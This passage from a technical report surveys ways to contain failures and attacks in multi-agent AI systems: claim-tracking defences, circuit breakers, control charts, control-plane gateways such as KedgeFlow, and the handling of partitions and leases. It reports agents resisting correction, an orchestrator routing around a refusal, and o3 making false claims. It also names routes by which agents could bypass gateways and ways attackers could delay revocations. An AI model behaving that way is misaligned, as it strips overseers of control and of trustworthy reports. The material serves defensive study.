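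Correcting an error early leaves less work to redo. Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at different steps and counted the rounds of faulty work that had built up by then. They counted 1.0 rounds when they corrected the error at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. This count measures how much work someone would have to redo. Xie and colleagues call the increase consensus inertia and describe it as growing resistance to correction, but the count would rise over time even if the agents accepted every correction immediately.

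There is some evidence that agents resist correction. The AI Village agents kept searching after people told them there was no list, although this is only one case. Reid and colleagues also cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues note that existing tests of conformity measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, not how hard it is to correct them afterwards.

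Replacing free text between agents with a fixed form, which Reid and colleagues call a structured handoff, can help catch errors early. In the office system, each entry on the reminder list could have a field for any later payment date and another for the document that authorises it. If the second field were empty or named a delivery note, ordinary code could stop the job. This check wouldn't catch a false date attributed to a genuine contract, so someone would still have to check important entries against the contract.

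The system can save checkpoints during a long task and, if an error gets through, return to the last one from before the error. This has the same limits as restoring an agent's memory.

### Tracking individual claims

Xie and colleagues also built a layer of software that checks the messages between agents without changing who talks to whom. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each message into individual claims.
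2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed.
3. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. If the record supports a claim, the layer lets it through.
4. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the treatment depends on the mode. The fast mode passes the claim on with a label marking it as unverified. The balanced mode checks such claims only when they come from influential agents, such as a hub. The strict mode checks all of them.

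The record also stores where each claim came from, so an investigator can trace an error back to its source.

The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with the false claim stated on its own and with both kinds of authoritative wording. They compared it with three other defences: agents that review their own messages, a filter called AGrail that blocks whole messages, and rules that restrict which agent can act next.

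| Defence | Result free of the error | Result also usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing rules | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

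In a separate test, runs without any defence used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Compared roughly with those runs, the fast mode uses almost three times as many tokens and the strict mode almost eight times as many. The strict mode's rate of stopping the error was only 5 percentage points higher than the fast mode's, so the extra tokens are probably worth using only when a mistake would be very damaging.

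The layer's reported rate of preventing final infection in at least 89% of runs holds only as an average for each mode. A third of the tests used the false claim with no added framing, which usually failed to infect the final result even without a defence. In the other two-thirds, the average was 86% for the fast mode and 93% for the strict mode. Rates were lowest on LangGraph, where the fast mode kept the error out of only 58.3% of results when the claim was presented as official policy. When it was presented as a security fix, the rate on LangGraph was 76.7% for all three modes.

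The layer's checks and warnings had almost no effect unless it also blocked false claims. When the researchers kept the checks but turned off blocking, 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence.

The layer can also make mistakes. In a test on claims labelled by people, one in five of the claims that its smaller model accepted as supported was unsupported. A larger version of the model made no such errors. A false claim that enters the confirmed record is particularly harmful because the layer may then reject true claims that contradict it.

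Checking also requires a reliable source. The researchers built a knowledge base for their tasks, but a company may have no such reference for facts like the terms of an informal agreement with a customer. The researchers also did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

In LangGraph, the layer's fast mode reduced the fitted growth per round from 1.65 to 1.12. That is still above 1, so under the growth rule the error should have kept spreading, but the number of adopters would take about six rounds to double instead of less than one and a half. Final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. The layer seems to have worked by slowing the spread until the task ended, so it might give less protection to an agent team that runs for weeks.

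### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a component from repeating an operation that keeps failing. In the office system, it could block queries to the customer database after five failures in a row, wait a minute and then allow one test query. If the test succeeded, normal work would resume. The request that could have caused 27 queries would stop after five, giving the database time to recover.

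The breaker has to be ordinary code outside the agents because an orchestrator may treat a refusal as an obstacle and look for another route, as Triedman and colleagues' experiments showed. All the agents that use the database should also share one breaker, because 20 agents with separate breakers could still send 100 failing queries before the last one stopped. However, an attacker could then cut off every agent by causing failures on purpose.

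Circuit breakers are less useful against the spread of false beliefs, because an agent that holds one usually produces no error code. Xie and colleagues' layer includes a breaker for the narrower problem of an agent that keeps resubmitting a claim the layer has rejected. After a set number of attempts, the layer removes claims that contradict the record and passes on uncertain ones with a high-risk label. This keeps the work moving, but an uncertain claim can get through if the agent keeps resubmitting it.

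### Isolating an agent

An operator can also cut off an agent that seems to be spreading an error. In the spread model, the effect depends on the agent's position. In the example with a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.4, removing one agent from the mesh of five reduces the growth per round from 1.8 to 1.5. Removing an outer agent from the star reduces it from 1.2 to 1.12. Removing the hub stops the spread, but it also stops the work, because the remaining agents can't reach one another.

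Isolation can therefore do more harm than the error. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the whole-message filter and the routing rules kept the error out of more than three-quarters of the results, but at most 16% of the runs using them produced a usable result without the error. Blocking individual claims preserved far more of the work.

The operator also has to know which agent to isolate. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity, so that operators can tell otherwise identical agents apart in the audit trail. Even a complete trail may not reveal a single agent at fault, since some failures result from many steps that were each reasonable. Isolating an agent also doesn't remove what it has already written. The AI Village's operator banned o3 after months of false claims, but a ban during the search for the contact list would have left the empty file in place.

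### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process changes. An operator measures something regularly, calculates its average and normal variation over a reference period, and raises an alarm when a new value falls too far from the average. In the office system, the measure could be the share of overdue customers that the orchestrator leaves off the reminder list. If this share averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 2% or above 8%.

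In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) apply this method to what agents know. Their system regularly asks every agent the same questions, converts the answers into numbers and combines them into one measure for the group. They tested it in a simulation of five GPT-4o mini agents where the correct answers to some questions changed over time.

Limits based on a fixed period caused repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. Limits based on a moving window of recent results avoided most of these alarms and still detected an agent that suddenly started giving false answers. But if the group's answers get worse gradually, the faulty answers become part of the moving window's normal range. Helm and colleagues proved that moving limits have this weakness under certain assumptions, and they suspect that every monitoring method faces a similar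 trade-off.

A company could reduce the problem by matching the type of limit to the type of fact. Fixed limits suit questions about the payment terms in a signed contract, because those terms should not change unless someone amends the contract. Moving limits suit questions about stock levels or prices better.

An alarm for the whole group doesn't identify the agent responsible. A separate chart for each agent would, but it would also cause more false alarms. With normally distributed measurements and limits of three standard deviations, each chart gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. If 100 agents each had an independent chart, about 24% of rounds would include at least one false alarm. An operator who isolated an agent after every alarm would soon isolate healthy ones, so it is better to respond to an alarm by examining the logs.

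## Control planes that decide what agents may do

A control plane consists of trusted components that decide what agents may do, and operators keep it separate from the agents that do the work. It acts earlier than circuit breakers and alarms, which respond after something has started to go wrong. To send an email or stop a server, an agent must submit a request, which ordinary code outside the agent carries out or refuses. Even an agent that an attacker has fully deceived can then do only what the control plane permits.

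### From network switches to agents

The idea of a control plane comes from computer networks. *The Road to SDN* (Feamster, Rexford and Zegura) traces a long series of attempts to separate control from the movement of data. The closest model for agents is *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), a design for company networks. Administrators of such networks usually configured rules by hand across many devices. Ethane put all the rules in one central controller and left almost no decisions to the switches.

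No two computers on an Ethane network could communicate without explicit permission. The switch sent the first packet of each new connection to the controller, which checked it against the policy. If the policy allowed the connection, the controller added an entry to every switch along the route, and the switches forwarded the remaining packets without sending them to the controller. The controller tied each packet to a physical port, a registered machine and a logged-in user, so administrators could write rules about people instead of addresses. It also logged these associations, so administrators could later find out who had tried to reach what.

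Ethane ran at Stanford for four months with more than 300 computers. *OpenFlow* (McKeown, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) proposed a standard interface between controllers and switches, so that one controller could program equipment from different manufacturers.

Two of Ethane's weaknesses also apply to agents. If computer A may send messages to B but not to C, and B may send messages to C, then B can relay A's messages to C. In the office system, the database agent has no mail account, but its text can still reach customers through the notification agent. Ethane also used the port number to infer what a user was doing, so two programs could disguise their traffic by agreeing on a different port. Similarly, a tool's name doesn't reliably show what an agent is using it for.

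*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues for controls outside the agent. It applies a classic principle of network design, which assigns a function to the endpoints of a network if only they can perform it completely. An agent that attackers can manipulate cannot reliably stop its own leaks, so leak prevention belongs outside the agent.

### Identity, delegation, policy and records

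A control plane must identify the agent making a request before it can decide whether to allow it. If an agent logs in as an employee, its actions look the same in the logs as the employee's. Registering each agent by hand is impractical because an agent may exist only for a single task. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that runs a small helper program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. An identity service checks facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. The control plane reads the agent's identity from the encrypted connection and ignores any name the agent puts in its message.

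An agent's identity, like a signature on a message, proves only which agent sent a request, not whether the agent's parts have changed. If someone alters a tool description that the agent reads, the agent's identity stays the same.

When one agent delegates to another, the second should not gain authority that the first lacked. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates an agent's authority as the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds and that have not expired. The office system's chain might look like this:

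| Member of the chain | Permission to send email |
|---|---|
| Sales manager | Any customer |
| Orchestrator, for this job | Customers with overdue invoices, until Friday |
| Notification agent | Any customer |
| Resulting authority | Customers with overdue invoices, until Friday |

The rule builds on capabilities, Hardy's solution to the confused deputy, and on macaroons, access tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. Here the rule limits the damage to overdue customers, but finding out whose text influenced a request still requires tracking untrusted data. Tallam's claim that the rule prevents confused deputies by design is therefore too strong.

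The policy then determines which requests to permit. Permission to use a payment service does not limit the recipient or the amount, so the policy has to cover both. Tallam also proposes responses between allowing and refusing, such as asking a person, changing the request or postponing it. The system built by Oswal and Cadeddu refuses anything that no rule permits. It also checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action instead of waiting for its credential to expire.

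Reliable records need protection from the people who run the system. Oswal and Cadeddu include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry and sign the result, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Customers can export the log and check it with a separate tool. An operator who controlled both the database and the signing system could still rewrite the whole log, but an earlier export would expose the change. The customer also has to check that the export is complete, because it may omit an important entry even if all the entries it contains are genuine.

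### One action in KedgeFlow

KedgeFlow, a control plane that He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, released in October 2026, combines these elements. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers wants to take server B out of service. The request goes through seven steps:

1. The agent proposes to stop server B, which is currently at version 41 of its recorded state. Software fixes the action, the server and the version, so the agent cannot change them later.
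2. An admission controller checks the proposal against the policy and against independent evidence, such as monitoring data or a person's review. A tool's reply claiming that someone approved the action does not count.
3. If the proposal passes, the control plane issues a grant, a signed permission for this agent to take this action on this server before a set time. The grant refers to an allowance that works only once. Any replacement grant refers to the same allowance.
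4. The agent sends its request and the grant to a gateway, the enforcement point that stands between agents and the server. The gateway checks the signature, the agent's identity and every detail of the request.
5. The gateway claims the allowance by marking it as used in a record that all gateways share. The check and the mark happen in a single step, so two gateways cannot both succeed.
6. The gateway obtains a credential for the server, confirms that the permission is still valid under the current policy, and sends the request. The agent never receives this credential.
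7. The server stops only if it is still at version 41. The gateway records the result, or records it as unknown if no clear answer comes back.

If planted text leads the agent to present its grant with server C as the target, the request no longer matches the grant and the gateway refuses it at step four. The allowance for server B remains unused. In tests, requests with a different server, different parameters or an altered grant never consumed an allowance.

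Step five prevents an agent from using a permission twice. When He and Yu sent 32 copies of a request at once, the gateway carried out one and refused 31. They also tested the shared record on its own, with either 32 or 128 clients competing for each allowance and with 1, 8 or 32 allowances at a time:

```
attempts:    (32 + 128) x (1 + 8 + 32) = 6,560
allowances:           2 x (1 + 8 + 32) =    82
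```

Only one attempt succeeded for each of the 82 allowances, and the other 6,478 were rejected. This was expected because the database behind the record is built to put competing changes in order. The test is a useful check that KedgeFlow uses the database correctly, but none of the attempts led to an action on a server.

A lost response is harder to handle, because the agent cannot tell whether the server stopped. In the test, a simulated server made the change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused the agent's second attempt, even though that attempt had a new request number. A later query can establish what happened but cannot send the request again. Refusing the second attempt is sensible for actions that do harm when repeated, such as payments. But if the first request never arrived, the work stays undone until someone establishes that a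 new permission is safe. He and Yu warn that some outcomes may never become clear.

The tests leave out most of what could go wrong in a company. All three copies of the database ran on one computer, so the tests did not cover machines losing contact with each other. They also did not cover restoring an old backup, which could make used allowances look new. He and Yu identify five points where a crash could interrupt an action but tested none of them. The simulated target rejected outdated requests, but some real services cannot check a condition and make a change in one step. Short scripts stood in for the admission controller and the compromised agent. The results therefore support the logic of the gateway's checks but provide little evidence about how a working deployment would perform.

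### Where other designs enforce their rules

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, January 2026) also places its checks between agents and tools. It converts each request into a standard form, so requests that differ only in field order have the same fingerprint. If the policy allows the action, Faramesh issues a signed permission tied to that fingerprint, and the tool will not run without it.

Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single computer. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without permission, and a million copies of one request never caused a second execution. But the paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, using a formula that subtracts executions without a valid permission. Taken literally, that means seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one. The two results are consistent only if the figure also counts attempts that the tool blocked.

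Faramesh and KedgeFlow prevent duplicates in different ways, and each handles a case that the other can get wrong. Faramesh recognises a duplicate by its content, so it might mistake next month's identical reminder for a repeat unless the request includes a date or invoice number. KedgeFlow recognises a duplicate by its allowance, so two separate approvals for the same job let the agent do it twice.

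Tallam's five-plane architecture has the broadest scope. Its reasoning plane makes a single decision based on the agent's plan, the chain of delegation and earlier events in the session, and the other four planes apply it to the network, identities, devices and data. In a test, the decision software took a few microseconds per decision, but nobody has yet tested the full system with live agents.

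*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A check on tool calls may miss a forbidden action because the request to run a script can look harmless even when the script isn't. Every program start, file change and network connection goes through the kernel, whichever script or program caused it. ActPlane also attaches labels to data as it moves, so it can stop a program that has read a password file from contacting an outside server. An agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but cannot weaken the rules it inherited.

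Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded tasks, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of tasks, where either permitted work continued or the agent corrected its violation. The four systems they compared it with scored between 45.3% and 53.7%. One of these was ActPlane without its explanations. It detected nearly as many violations, but the agent corrected only 27, compared with 86 when it received explanations. An agent that learns which rule it broke is apparently less likely to keep looking for a way around it. This may not hold for an agent that an attacker controls, since the explanation could help it evade the rule.

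Like Oswal and Cadeddu's identity system, network-level control puts a sidecar next to each agent, but here the sidecar inspects messages. Tran and colleagues propose a design in which fixed rules handle clear cases and a language model considers the purpose and context of the rest. The sidecar can allow a message, remove sensitive parts, block it or ask a person. The proposal has no test results.

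| Design | Where it enforces rules | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KedgeFlow | Gateway to the resource | The exact request, the agent and its permission | Actions that reach the resource another way |
| Faramesh | Between agents and tools | The standard form of each request | The intention behind a request |
| Five-plane | One decision, applied in four places | The plan, the delegation chain and the session | Anything the four planes do not cover |
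| ActPlane | Operating-system kernel | Programs, files and connections on one computer | File contents and what remote services do |
| Network sidecars | Each agent's connections | Messages, tool calls and their recipients | What happens after data leaves the company |

None of these positions can enforce every rule alone. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that a system like ActPlane could enforce 45%. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% covered matters the operating system cannot check, such as writing style. A company whose agents run code would probably need both a kernel-level control and a gateway.

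### What mediation costs

Oswal and Cadeddu, whose system is running in a few private pilots, describe four drawbacks. The first is delay, because every action waits for a message to the control plane, a decision and a write to the log. Signing the log adds to the delay, since each entry has to wait for the previous one. The system could instead sign entries shortly after the action, but someone could then alter a record before it was signed.

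Measurements from the other designs suggest that the delay is often small. Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to make a decision, and 95% of decisions took under 9.61 milliseconds, excluding network time. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent tasks by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues put a single call to a language model at two to ten seconds, so a user would rarely notice a few extra milliseconds.

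The other drawbacks may matter more. Each agent needs a sidecar, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption. The first controlled agent needs several times as much code as an uncontrolled one, although later agents can reuse most of it. Because the control plane refuses requests it cannot check, an outage of the control plane stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu do not measure any of these drawbacks, so a company cannot use their account to estimate a budget.

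A control plane also reduces privacy. To decide whether an agent may send an email, the control plane may need to read the recipient, the subject or the whole text. A rule that refuses unknown actions does not limit how much of this data the control plane receives.

Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simpler checks inside an agent's own software, instead of a control plane, when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works only within one trusted system and will never have to prove to outsiders what it did.

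### Actions that nobody foresaw

The security writer disesdi argues in *The Agentic Control Plane Is Fake* that the idea is incoherent. Agents are useful because they do things nobody planned, and they accept an unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can list their possible actions in advance. A company that restricts an agent until its behaviour is predictable has built an automated workflow that ordinary code could run more cheaply and safely.

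In the 64 projects, 73.6% of the rules about visible actions or files could not be enforced from their text alone. For example, a system can enforce "Run the tests before committing" only if it knows which command runs the tests in that project.

A short rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. A payment limit of $500 applies to every request an agent could write, including those its designers did not anticipate. Limits on individual actions also leave the agent free to choose the order in which it takes them. Ten permitted actions can form 100,000 sequences of five, and a fixed workflow would follow only a few of them.

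The policy also need not be complete at the start. When an agent tries something that no rule covers, the system built by Oswal and Cadeddu refuses the action and records its type, so an operator can decide whether to permit it. The system keeps one record per type, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill the log. It stores the names of the request's fields but not their contents, because nobody has yet decided which contents are safe to keep.

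Agents can also help turn general instructions into exact rules. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules that ActPlane could enforce, at about three cents each. But a rule that runs without errors can still be wrong. In the main test, ActPlane disrupted 18 permitted tasks, 17 of them because rules were too broad. Revising the rules once after missed violations raised the detection rate from 77.2% to 94.7%.

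disesdi is therefore right that a control plane cannot make an agent's reasoning predictable, and right that many narrow tasks don't need an agent. It does not follow that nobody can limit an agent's effects. The more serious problem is a harmful use of a permitted action. When He and Yu deliberately gave KedgeFlow a policy that was too permissive, it approved a harmful request, and every later check worked as designed.

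### Permitted steps that combine into harm

Even a careful policy can permit two actions that are safe separately but harmful together. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and email people outside the company might leak a file by reading it and then emailing it. Tallam addresses this by recording what has happened in a session, so that reading a confidential file removes the permission to send email outside the company. ActPlane's labels can enforce similar rules on a single computer.

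This is harder when the steps belong to different agents. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three servers and needs at least two of them. Two agents each ask to stop a different server for maintenance, and the control plane checks both requests while all three servers are running:

```
agent 1 stops server A:   3 - 1 = 2 left   permitted
agent 2 stops server B:   3 - 1 = 2 left   permitted
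both servers stop:        3 - 2 = 1 left   the service fails
```

Neither agent has been deceived, and both follow their permissions. Single-use allowances do not prevent the conflict, because each agent has its own. Checking each server's version does not prevent it either, because stopping A leaves B's version unchanged. Keeping a memory of each session would not reveal the conflict if the agents worked in separate sessions.

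The control plane has to treat spare capacity as shared among the agents. If three servers are running and two are required, only one is spare. Approving the first agent's request to stop server A would reserve that spare capacity, and the second agent would have to wait. If the response to the first request is lost, the reservation has to stay in place, because server A may have stopped. The system that manages the servers should also count how many are running in the same step as it stops one, because another could crash after the approval.

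He and Yu propose such reservations but have not built them. Reservations would work here because someone knows the service needs two servers. A control plane cannot reserve a resource that nobody has identified as shared, so the objection still holds for combinations that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

### Ways around the gateway

A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. An agent might get around it by finding an old password, opening a remote session, using an administrator's program or starting another agent that has its own access. In a large company, people also create agents that the security team does not know about, and those agents will not request permission from the control plane.

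The main defense against agents bypassing the gateway is to keep credentials away from them, so that the resource refuses requests from anyone but the gateway. KedgeFlow and Faramesh blocked the direct requests in their tests. However, KedgeFlow's test covered only three routes to its simulated server, which would have accepted a stolen gateway credential.

A company therefore has to find every program that can change an important resource, not just every agent. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing the agents that appear in the company's code, the agents that are running and the credentials it has issued. A program that is running and has a credential, but does not appear in the code, deserves attention first. They have written software for part of this search, but their control plane does not yet use it.

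### The control plane as a target

Putting decisions in one place gives attackers a valuable target. An attacker who takes over the component that signs permissions can approve any action, and every gateway will accept those permissions as genuine. An attacker who can change the policy doesn't need to forge a signature. Without a control plane, an attacker might have to compromise many agents to gain the same power.

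Without a control plane, agents that read emails and web pages from strangers would have to hold credentials themselves. A control plane can run on ordinary code that treats such text only as data, which makes it much harder to deceive. This advantage shrinks if a language model takes part in the decisions. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get a forbidden action approved by manipulating the context their model receives.

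Operators can also divide power within the control plane by having different people and programs write policy, approve requests and hold signing keys. However, He and Yu warn that a single attack can compromise roles that run in the same process. Oswal and Cadeddu make their own automated tools request permission the same way their customers' agents do, so the tools have no privileged way around the checks.

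Control planes can also fail without an attacker. Oswal and Cadeddu report that their log verifier once checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed "ready". The status depended on the absence of errors, and a verifier that checks nothing finds no errors. Operators could catch such faults by regularly submitting a forbidden request and an altered log entry, and confirming that the system rejects both.

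### Who can run a control plane

All these designs assume that someone has the authority to set the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share.

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. It can require them all to use the same gateway, and it can store their credentials outside the agents and switch off any agent. The office system is in this setting as long as its agents deal only with one another and with people.

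In the second setting, several organisations agree on common rules, or a marketplace sets rules for everyone who joins. Each organisation still governs its own agents, so no participant can inspect or stop all the agents. Each company could run the gateway to its own resources while a shared body issues identities and keeps a common log. Permissions for a shared resource need more coordination. KedgeFlow requires a single record for each allowance, because two companies with separate records could both accept the same permission. The participants would have to agree on who keeps that record and how to settle disputes about it.

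When agents belong to parties that don't know each other, no one can run a control plane for all of them. Reid and colleagues describe distrust as the default in this setting, with each organisation containing and verifying every interaction. Voluntary identity standards could help an organisation recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but would not let it control that agent. The organisation can still protect its own side. For example, the office system's gateway can limit which customers receive an email and what data it contains, but not what a customer's assistant does with the email.

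A company can move into this third setting without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer or supplier starts using their own agent, a system built to deal with people changes. The company may not notice, because the agent's messages can come from the same address as before.

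## Keeping agents safe when connections fail or are attacked

A gateway that checks requests against a control plane needs a working connection to it. A network partition, which leaves groups of components unable to reach each other, can cut that connection. Agents cut off from the control plane may still be running but unable to get their work approved.

### The choice that a partition forces

Suppose a company runs five replicas, or copies, of its control plane so that one crash doesn't stop every agent. A network fault then separates three of them from the other two:

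```
replicas A, B, C          |   replicas D, E
an operator revokes       |   an agent asks to use
a permission here         |   the same permission here
```

The revocation cannot reach replicas D and E, because no message crosses the break. If they answer from their own records, they approve an action that the company has just forbidden. If they refuse all requests, they also block agents whose permissions are still valid.

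The CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance) states that a system that shares data cannot guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. A consistent system answers as if it had a single, up-to-date copy of its data, and an available one answers every request. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch credit the idea to Eric Brewer, who introduced it in 2000.

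A common way to keep replicas consistent is to let only a majority decide. Any two groups of three replicas out of five share at least one member, so two majorities cannot reach contradictory decisions. When replicas D and E are cut off from the other three, they have to refuse requests even if they are working perfectly, because they cannot detect whether the others have crashed or are still making decisions. According to the blog post *Paper summary* (2015), a well-known algorithm for shared storage also blocks any request that reaches a replica on the minority side.

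Network partitions are rare, so a system can have both consistency and availability most of the time. In *CAP Twelve Years Later*, published on InfoQ, Brewer calls the common summary of the CAP theorem as a choice of two properties out of three misleading because it oversimplifies the tensions between them. He recommends that a system detect a partition, enter an explicit mode that limits some operations, and repair any mistakes afterwards.

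The limits can differ between policies. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) holds that slightly outdated shared records are good enough for most policies, but that the most sensitive policies may need strict consistency. For instance, replicas D and E could keep approving searches of a product catalogue while refusing payments.

### Why an attacker might cut a link

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can choose which link to cut and when, for example to delay a revocation. If an operator tries to revoke the permissions of the office system's hijacked notification agent, an attacker who blocks the revocation can keep using those permissions until they expire.

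*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how many actions agents could take under an outdated policy in a proposed control system for hospitals and other regulated settings. EHV confirms its policy every 60 seconds. An emergency signal can force an earlier update, but an attacker who blocks the signal can keep the old policy in force for up to 59 seconds. At Sharma's example rate of 500,000 actions an hour, agents would take about 8,194 actions in that time.

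Cutting links can also turn a safe group of agents into an unsafe one. Seven agents can in principle reach agreement despite two traitors. If an attacker isolates three of the honest agents, the remaining four include both traitors, but four agents can tolerate only one.

Some systems switch to a smaller model when they lose contact with the cloud, which gives an attacker another reason to disconnect them. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) points out that cloud systems often rely on the broad knowledge of leading models as an implicit safety mechanism, and that a model with about 4 billion parameters lacks this protection. An attacker whose injection fails against the large model could jam the connection and try again on the small one.

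If agents stop when they lose contact, an attacker can shut them down by cutting the link. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker could keep every EHV agent in an area halted by jamming the network or tampering with the service that turns names into network addresses. Sharma still rates the remaining risk from long partitions as low, which makes sense only if harm includes unsafe actions but not lost service.

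In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, Imani and Lan (2026) argue that even a small disruption can break up a team if it comes while agents are replanning or handing over tasks, although every member is working normally. For example, if two drones are exchanging search areas and one receives the message late, both may search the same area and leave the other area unwatched. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments.

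### Refusing, allowing or acting within limits

A system fails closed if it refuses actions when it cannot reach the component that should approve them, and fails open if it allows them. Oswal and Cadeddu favour failing closed because the guarantees of a control plane that fails open hold only when nothing is wrong. Failing closed requires the control plane to be as reliable as the most critical agent it governs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls failing closed the only acceptable default when regulations require the controls.

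Faramesh also refuses or postpones an action when it cannot reach a decision, and it did so in all 200 of Fatmi's tests of timeouts and the kill switch. Each permission records the version of the policy behind it, and none of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated version succeeded. But a checkpoint can detect an outdated version only if it has a record of the current one, which it presumably always had in these tests because they ran on a single computer.

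Google Cloud's advice puts more weight on keeping agents running. In *Disconnected but resilient* (March 2026), Meyer and Larmanjat recommend degraded modes for drones, vehicles and industrial equipment. A disconnected agent would switch from a large cloud model to a smaller local one and keep its current context. Fixed interlocks between the model and its tools would block dangerous actions whatever the model's output. The article gives no test results. However, the context may already contain planted text, which the weaker model would then have to resist.

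*Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) proposes a similar interlock. Ordinary code on the device checks every action, whether a local or a cloud model chose it, so the check works without a connection. It could stop an agent from overheating a boiler, for example. The design has been evaluated only conceptually.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the action is specified. A refund can wait until the network recovers, but a moving car can't. At 30 metres per second, it covers 300 metres in ten seconds, and stopping suddenly in a motorway lane could cause a crash. The car has to take further actions to reach a safe state, such as steering, slowing down and pulling off the road, so it needs permission for all of them before it sets out.

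Sharma considers halting an agent strictly preferable to letting it act on an outdated policy, citing medical monitoring and power grids as examples. That seems too broad, since an agent monitoring a patient can do harm by halting. It should at least take the action of alerting a nurse first.

Restricted local authority is a compromise in which the agent may take a short list of actions without contacting the control plane:

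| Response | What a disconnected agent may do | What an attacker gains by cutting the link | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Nothing that needs approval | A shutdown | Payments, deletions and other actions that can wait |
| Fail open | Anything it requests | Actions without checks | Harmless actions, such as reading public information |
| Restricted local authority | Actions on a list approved in advance | Use of that list until its limits run out | Vehicles, monitoring and essential local services |

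As with other permissions, ordinary code outside the agent has to enforce this list.

### How long a lease can outlive its revocation

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the control plane renews it. It ends even if no message gets through, but it can also continue for a while after a revocation that the gateway never received. Take a ten-minute lease:

```
12:00   the control plane renews the lease
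12:02   the link fails, and an operator revokes the lease
12:10   the lease expires

10 - 2 = 8 minutes of use after the revocation
```

The delay in this case is at most eight minutes. If the operator revoked the lease at 12:07, the agent would have only three minutes left. A one-minute lease would cut the delay to less than a minute, but any outage longer than a minute would stop honest agents too.

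Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a lease-like system that works in seconds. A parent agent, such as an orchestrator, signs a short message called a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each worker attaches the latest one to its requests. The service that receives a request checks the signature with a stored key and rejects heartbeats that are too old by its own clock. It doesn't have to contact anyone. When an operator stops the orchestrator, the heartbeats stop, and every agent below it loses access within:

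```
30 s maximum age + 10 s between heartbeats + clock error
  = about 40 s
```

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in a test on one workstation. In another test, with heartbeats every two seconds, a completely disconnected worker lost access after eight seconds, as predicted. The paper reports a 90-fold improvement over access tokens that last an hour, but the improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold.

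Even a short delay leaves time for many actions. Deochake set five GPT-4o mini workers to make tool calls continuously, then killed their orchestrator. The workers made 48 more calls over the next 11.9 seconds and none after that. With tokens that lasted an hour, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

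In a simulation of 100 workers, random packet loss that dropped 10% of heartbeats made services wrongly refuse only 0.15% of requests. Jamming would be much worse because it can block every heartbeat, which would freeze a healthy team after 40 seconds. An operator can have the parent sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, or allow a grace period, but either change lets revoked agents keep working for longer.

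The 40 seconds also begin only when the parent stops signing heartbeats. If an attacker cut off the operator from a misbehaving orchestrator, the orchestrator could keep signing them for its workers. It would lose its own access only if it depended on heartbeats from a higher authority.

Leases of any length depend on accurate clocks. In Deochake's tests, agents kept their access for up to 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow. A fast clock makes the service reject valid heartbeats. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by about 1.7 seconds a day, so a disconnected device's clock could be off by 30 seconds in less than three weeks.

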